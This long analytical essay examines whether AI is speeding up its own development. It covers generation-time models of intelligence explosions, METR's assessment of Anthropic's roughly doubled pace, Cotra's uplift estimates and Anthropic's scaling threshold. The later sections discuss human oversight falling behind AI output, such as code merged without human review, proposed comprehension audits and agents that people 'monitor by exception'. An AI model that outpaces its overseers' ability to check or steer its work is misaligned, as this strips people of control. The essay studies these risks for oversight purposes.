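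With p at 0.9 and s at 10,000, the whole project runs 9.99 times as fast. Raising s to a million increases this only to 10, so it hardly matters which of Lovelock's factors is right. But cutting the waiting from 10% of the original time to 1% would make the project run 99 times as fast, even with s at 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to present estimates. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

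### Why the length of a round matters

The length of a round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time, includes time spent waiting as well as thinking. Researchers who study populations and epidemics already use the term. For a human population, generation time is the average age of parents when their children are born.

In the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, there is no generation time, so every gain feeds back at once. If r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1, with time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If the system instead collects its gain of A² only at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A is then finite on every date, however large the yearly gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

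Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel, the chip designers are software that speeds up with the chips. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit within four years. Lovelock's ever-quicker steps would need a mechanism of this kind.

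Rounds can also shrink towards zero too slowly for the system to complete infinitely many in a finite time. Suppose round n takes 12/n months, so the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. After ten years the system has completed about 12,000 rounds, and the latest took about 40 minutes. But the total time still grows without limit as the rounds continue.

Ord's condition covers all these cases. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. A reaches infinity on a definite date exactly when

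T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other, and how fast the rounds get shorter matters most. In one of Ord's examples, a system multiplies its capability by 2^A in every round, but the length of its nth round is proportional to 1/n, so it never reaches infinity. Another system adds only 1/n to its capability in the nth round, but it does reach infinity because the length of that round is proportional to 1/n^1.01.

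Growth can also outpace every exponential without reaching infinity. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then

dA/dt = kA log A

If A starts at 10 and takes a year to reach 100, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. A is squared each year, but it never becomes infinite. Continuous models like this one produce such growth only in a narrow range of cases. Ord argues that it becomes the normal form of accelerating growth once each round of improvement takes time.

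### What a minimum generation time would do

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If the halving rounds can't get shorter than one month, the first four take 22.5 months and each later round takes one month. If each round improves the system by 10%, its capability roughly triples every year from then on, and the growth rate stops rising. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear.

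Progress could still be fast even if each generation took a minimum amount of time. If each monthly round doubled capability, a year would multiply it by 4,096. Ord points out that even if AI only sped up progress tenfold, each year would bring a decade's worth at the human pace. He considers this dangerous enough even if the shape of the progress curve stayed the same.

Ord sketches a plausible sequence in which growth starts as an exponential at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off near some limit on capability. During the acceleration, nobody could tell from the current rate alone where growth would end, because his condition depends on the whole future series of rounds.

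Some measures can reach infinity without much consequence. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100%. Ord says the same of METR's time horizon. A system with an infinite time horizon might still learn slowly or lack originality.

Since so much depends on generation times, Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives useful figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute, but it doesn't include generation times.

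### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The minimum length of a round of improvement depends partly on how far thought can replace experiments. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human could do about 14 months of human thinking about what to try next while it waits an hour for a result. It could choose its experiments better, answer several questions with one run and stop hopeless runs early. But it might still need to run the experiment, because people can't reliably predict from theory how a new training method will behave.

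Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour and experimental compute matter equally at the start, a standard formula is

progress = (½ · labour^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ · compute^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. The table shows how much faster progress would get if labour grew and compute stayed the same.

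| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times as much | 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise, but there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more. The three cases are still fairly close together at ten times the labour, so they are hard to tell apart using past data, in which labour and compute grew together.

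Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute by its total amount, labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes. When they measured it relative to the size of the leading models, the two appeared to be complements, meaning each is of little use without the other. The second measure assumes that researchers need to test ideas at close to full scale. If so, a company with ten times the chips and models ten times as large could run no more tests than before. The result is inconclusive because it depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, treat experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks.

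Evidence from inside a company suggests the opposite, but it is hard to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that one of METR's main conclusions about Anthropic was that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

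A company that keeps buying chips may not notice a shortage of compute that would appear if it stopped. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

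Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration it found at Anthropic to AI. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. That estimate is based on Anthropic's incentives, so figures for its research compute would be a better test. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's progress would speed up less without a growing supply of chips.

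### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments only partly get around the shortage, because many of their results don't hold for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. In Davidson's made-up figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times as large. A researcher who could do only the small run would hardly notice the benefit. Some methods that help at large scale do harm at small scale, so researchers would reject them after a small test.

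In 2025, Hans Gundlach and co-authors found that part of what looked like progress in algorithms had depended on companies also making their training runs larger. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and a survey of other work, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute.

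This weakens the case for an intelligence explosion from software alone, in which compute would stay roughly constant. Davidson gives an example of the correction:

1. In 2025, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026, it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem to be about 3.3 times as efficient.
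3. With only 10²⁵ operations, the new methods produce a weaker model, which the old methods could match with 2.5 × 10²⁵. At constant compute, the gain is therefore 2.5-fold.

In growth-rate terms, this correction lowers the estimated return to research by about a quarter. A return of 1.2 would allow an explosion, but the correction reduces it to 0.9, which is too low.

Davidson still expects the real effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow much less in that time than in a year. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to check it. Many estimates of the return are close enough to 1 that even a modest correction could matter.

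Data may be another constraint. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, so the study may have missed methods that help mainly at large scale. If the result also holds for large models, the speed of improvement depends heavily on finding and filtering good text. AI can filter existing text quickly, but it can't always speed up the supply of new information from the world. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

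Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

These statements are consistent because most spending on research compute goes on work other than final training runs, as Denain and Wu estimated for three companies. A company can make most of its progress through better algorithms and still find that compute limits how fast it discovers them. By Kaplan's account, much faster progress doesn't require much larger final runs, but AI may still need more chips for experiments to keep up the pace.

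### Training runs, chips and power

Some rounds of self-improvement are already short. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, roughly one every four hours. Ord thinks a system could redesign a scaffold in seconds, but he expects such fast loops to run out of useful changes quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Improving the model's main training takes months.

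AI could shorten those months by making training more efficient. If a new method halves the compute needed, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, or use the full time to train a better one. It can't get both benefits in full, but the cycle keeps speeding up only if each new model is better than the last and takes less time to train. Ord expects the speeding up to stop when training time reaches some minimum.

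Better chips take longer still. An AI might design a chip in an afternoon, but processing the silicon wafer usually takes months, and a new factory takes years to build. Some advances also need new manufacturing equipment first. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, took from the 1980s until around 2019 to reach mass production. Ord expects a successor to take decades too. The main weakness of Solomonoff's model is that it leaves out these delays, so faster thought immediately shortens the time to the next chip. AI could improve the factories as well, but someone would still have to build and test the new machinery.

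Chips also need electricity, and new power stations and grid connections can take years. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power or capital may limit the growth of compute. Existing chips would keep running, so software could still improve, but it would matter more whether thought can replace experiments.

Companies could also choose to lengthen the rounds. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that they set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures of this kind, and says AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches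 models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much better at AI research.

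## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Until recently, outsiders could judge the pace of AI progress only from the models that companies released and the figures they chose to publish. Anthropic gave a small METR team much more access from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

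In an assessment published on November 5, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the result is right. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate.

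### The evidence for a doubled pace

The public part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, because it knew when each had become available to most employees. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

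The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. Brinsa explains that the interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. This kind of index also depends on an assumption about how much harder some tasks are than others, which determines how many points a model gains by solving the next few tasks. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

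Measurement also gets harder as models improve. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. If a model scores 98%, its successor can gain only two points, however much better it is, so the index comes to depend on the few benchmarks that still separate the two. METR has the same problem with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

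Besides benchmarks, METR saw Anthropic's figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public can't see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, for instance, or the details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

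The public argument is therefore inconclusive, and readers have to take the private one on trust. One reason to trust it is that METR doesn't seem to have been seeking this result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

There are also reasons for caution. METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as AP (2026) points out, while its chief executive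 was calling for AI development to slow down. A finding of rapid progress could help the share sale and support the call for a slowdown.

### Compute, staff, benchmarks and the baseline

If Anthropic's pace did double, AI isn't necessarily the cause, because a company can also get faster by using more compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But that doesn't by itself rule out an increase in compute for experiments, which would let researchers test more ideas. Tadepalli's argument that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration relies on such an increase.

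Hiring could also explain an acceleration. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. But Anthropic was hiring before October 2025 too, so the old pace already includes the effect of a growing staff. Hiring would explain an acceleration only if the staff had grown much faster than before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress through hiring alone would take four times as many researchers as the old trend would have supplied, and more if they get in one another's way. A few exceptional recruits could also have a disproportionate effect, which would not show up in headcount data.

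The scores might also have risen because Anthropic tuned its models more closely to the benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them distorts the result. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, though the second is more flattering to Anthropic. Under either explanation, progress on gradable tasks may still have outrun progress on everything else. Epoch AI raises the same concern about its own measurements, warning that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

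The size of the measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Epoch AI also found an earlier acceleration in 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it probably includes some months of slower progress from before that acceleration. If the index rose at 10 points a year for the first six months of the baseline and at 16 points a year for the other 13, the average would be about 14, and 1.9 times that is about 27. That is only about 1.7 times the rate of 16 points a year just before the change.

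METR judges that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. If AI supplied half, it would have raised the pace to 1.45. Even the smaller effect would be large, given that AI tools may not have sped up engineers at all in early 2025.

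The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". So AI seems to be helping people build its successors, but still seems some way from building them unaided.

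### Cotra's inference from twofold to tenfold

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. In Cotra's account, a model's capability depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, with two doublings from more training compute and two from better algorithms. Twice that pace would be eight doublings a year. If training compute still supplies two, algorithms must supply the other six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds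 of earlier progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

This assumes that points on the index track doublings of effective compute, and that training compute kept growing at the same rate. METR's finding supports the second assumption, but the first is less certain, for the same reasons that the index is uncertain.

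The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Because research also needs experimental compute, Cotra assumes that

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

If experimental compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup. Progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. The answer changes considerably under other assumptions:

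| Assumption | Labour needed for twice the algorithmic progress | Labour needed for three times |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's equation | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Cotra's equation, with experimental compute at twice its old path | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| Labour and compute are easier to substitute (σ = 2) | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
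| Labour and compute are harder to substitute (σ = 0.5) | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

If σ is as low as in the last row, something besides labour must have contributed to the acceleration. The third row is the kind of case Tadepalli has in mind.

In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift to maintain the new pace. Since the faster progress has already lasted several months, Cotra raises the estimate, previously four to nine times, to about ten times.

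This step may be the weakest, because the result depends so much on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold a year and now grows twice as fast, or ninefold a year. Suppose also that the return to research is 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' baseline. After six months, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace, so each further gain takes 1.7 times as much research input. If labour has to make up the whole difference, the uplift must rise from four to 12, and to 36 after a year.

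Almost nobody thinks that Anthropic's researchers are 36 times as productive. Perhaps ideas have become harder to find more slowly than assumed, or the speedup began gradually, or extra experimental compute caused part of it. Cotra's tenfold figure is a reasonable middle guess, but the same reasoning can give threefold or thirtyfold without any obviously bad assumption. Cotra also says that substantially more or less is plausible.

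A tenfold uplift of this kind would speed up work more than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, reading, thinking and typing ten times as fast. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved that by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### What staff say about their own speed

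Cotra finds support in informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted by adding emoji to messages in the company's Slack chat, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The match between 10 and 12 is weak evidence, because developers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

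Running Cotra's first two steps backwards shows what such claims imply. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll was a fourfold productivity gain. By Cotra's equation, that would double the rate of algorithmic progress and make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Such a gain would be remarkable if real, so Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the figure and asked Anthropic what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. A twofold gain would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa (2026) treats twofold as the minimum, but others at METR dispute this.

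METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before, in a May 2026 review of the company's February report on the risks of its models (METR, 2026). The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. The staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

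### What the companies' own figures measure

Companies also count what their AI systems produce. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, up from eight times in the second quarter. Anthropic's models plainly did not start improving more than five times as fast from one quarter to the next. Once AI writes nearly all the code, other steps limit progress, and The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

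A more informative number is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put it at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. If that 26% took no human time, and people spent the time saved on the rest of the work, the company would get about 1.35 times as much done. A tenfold uplift would also require Claude to make people more than seven times as fast at the work they still lead. That is possible, but the 26% figure isn't evidence for it.

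OpenAI says the share of its research compute that goes to coding agents has risen a hundredfold. That could be a rise from 0.1% to 10%, and the figure measures how much compute the agents use rather than how useful their work is. Still, chips that run agents are not available for experiments, so OpenAI presumably expects the agents to be worth more than the experiments they displace.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

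A month later, in an interview covered by The News International, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements can be true, although the second sounds like a reversal. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI could be doing a great deal of useful work while only keeping progress at its usual rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains made since the October report, or used the phrase loosely for any AI help in building models.

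The difference between the two companies is harder to explain. If AI were enough to double the pace at Anthropic, we would expect some acceleration at Google DeepMind, which has strong models of its own and far more money. Google DeepMind may use its agents less well, the two indices may measure different things, or other causes may explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks. Outsiders can't tell without comparable data from both companies.

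### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its rules for managing severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
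2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but that Anthropic also considered more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

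Alongside its main assessment, METR published a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra replied that, going by METR's assessment and the wording of the policy, Anthropic had already met it.

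Most objections to Cotra's reading concern the first condition. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, whereas METR used a 19-month average that may include a slow period. A faster baseline would bring the multiple below two. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. However, AI may already have helped a little during METR's baseline period, in which case the comparison understates the change.

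The wording, however, supports Cotra's position. The first condition is met if Anthropic expects a doubling, and the second requires only that AI is a plausible cause. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. The threshold is meant to give early warning, so waiting for such precision makes little sense, and Anthropic would do better to treat the threshold as crossed.

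### A single step or a pace that keeps rising

If a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rises by 30 in one year, the jump could be a one-off before a return to the old pace, the start of a faster steady pace, or the start of continuous acceleration. The table shows the total gain in each case.

| Pattern | After 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
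| A jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 22.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| A pace that doubles once | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| A pace that keeps rising | 11 | 30 | 56 | 90 |

After a year, all three companies have progressed twice as much as before. METR had about a year of data after October 2025, so its headline figure can't distinguish between their patterns of progress. Only results from models released or used within the year can do that, and there are few such models.

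Mowshowitz says that the public models alone support a case for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Such a jump could come from an unusually large model, which a company can't repeat every few months. But the newer models that Anthropic kept for internal use continue the faster trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Brinsa also reports that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

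That is decent evidence against the first pattern but little evidence for or against the other two. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models to the analysis, and both numbers fall well within METR's interval, so it may not reflect a rising pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks over the next year, but this is a prediction, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

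If Cotra is right that ideas are getting harder to find, the uplift from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at double its old pace. If the uplift stopped growing, progress would soon slow towards its old rate. For the pace to keep rising, the uplift must grow faster still. Even a rising pace might not be self-sustaining, because Anthropic kept adding chips and staff throughout the period that METR studied.

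## What it would mean to outpace the designers, and who expects it

Even if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it hasn't necessarily outpaced the people who work there. They might still understand what it produces and decide what it does next. Someone who predicts that machines will outpace their designers could mean any of three things:

- Machines do AI research better than their designers.
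- Progress runs faster than the designers can understand or check it.
- The designers no longer decide what to build next.

Machines could outpace their designers by surpassing their abilities, becoming too complex for them to understand, or making decisions in their place. Each can happen without the others. A calculator is better at arithmetic than the engineers who made it, but they understand how it works and still make their own decisions. People can lose track of a large program even if no machine helped to write it. A company could leave its research decisions to a system worse at research than its staff because the system was cheaper. Lovelock predicted that machines would outpace people in all three senses, and he didn't separate them.

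### A proof that people could follow

A quantum computer can sometimes answer a question after reading far less of its input than an ordinary computer would have to, but the largest known reductions rely on a hidden pattern in the input. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture implying that quantum computers have no exponential advantage of this kind for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

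The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose variables are 0 or 1 and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if the value varies enough, some single variable must have a noticeable influence on it. That influence may shrink as d grows, but no faster than a fixed power of d, however many variables there are. An ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit until the answer is nearly settled.

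The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system on the conjecture, using an Anthropic model that is not public. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four mathematicians who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and sent comments. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that they have since written an exposition of it. He had not yet understood the proof himself, but believed it because Lean had certified it and these experts had understood it.

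The machine did better than the specialists here, some of whom had built their whole research programmes around the problem, though Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof with some more years. AI outpaced the specialists in skill but not in the other two senses, because they could follow the result once they had it, and people had chosen the problem and then picked related ones for the system to try.

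A month earlier, human understanding had fallen much further behind. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, only some of them with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had OpenAI's Astra assemble claims scattered across it.

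A group of experts that needed a month to check each result would need 31 years to check all 372. Many groups can work at once, but only a few people are qualified to judge some of these proofs. Even if people can understand each proof, there may be too many to check.

Mathematicians can tolerate such a backlog, because a proof checker lets them rely on a theorem before anyone understands why it is true. AI researchers have no equivalent program to certify that a change to a model's training data hasn't made the model slightly less honest.

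### More work than people can check

The same thing can happen in ordinary programming. In June 2025, the technology chief of a customer-support software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2. AI explains only part of that increase. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

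The company's total number of code changes more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The shares in the study imply roughly these counts for every 100 changes in early 2025:

| Code changes | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 | 260 |
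| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through without any human review rose about ninefold. Developers later reversed the same share of changes as before, so the lighter checking did no obvious harm. However, fewer people were looking closely, so some faults may have gone unnoticed and never been reversed.

Managers still set the goals, so the company kept control of what it built, but it had lost some of its first-hand knowledge of its own code.

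Staff at AI companies describe the same loss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher said there was no choice but to have a second copy of Astra read what the first had produced, although people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are individual remarks, but they fit the figures from the software company. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too hard for an expert.

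They propose a test. An independent auditor picks an experiment or a change to a training method, and the people responsible explain it in a meeting, without AI doing the analysis for them. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can. If f is the share of work that its makers don't understand, and an auditor checks n randomly chosen pieces, the chance of catching at least one failure is

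1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits catch a failure 99% of the time. When 5% would fail, it takes 90.

A sample like this can reveal a widespread problem at a company, but it probably won't include the one badly understood change that matters most. The standard also doesn't require staff to explain why a finished model behaves as it does, because the field as a whole doesn't yet know. Staff could therefore pass by understanding how they trained a model, without being able to say what it will do.

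Losing understanding also weakens control. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That seems slightly too strong, since a manager who can't follow the code can still cancel the project, though she may not know when she should.

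Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, says the company is pushing towards a further stage, in which Claude starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". People would still choose the overall aim, but the machines would make most of the smaller decisions about how to reach it.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to interviews in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever more advanced AI until the process "no longer requires human intervention". Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. One scientist at a leading company expected gradual change and rejected the idea that "one day somebody will try it and get it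 working".

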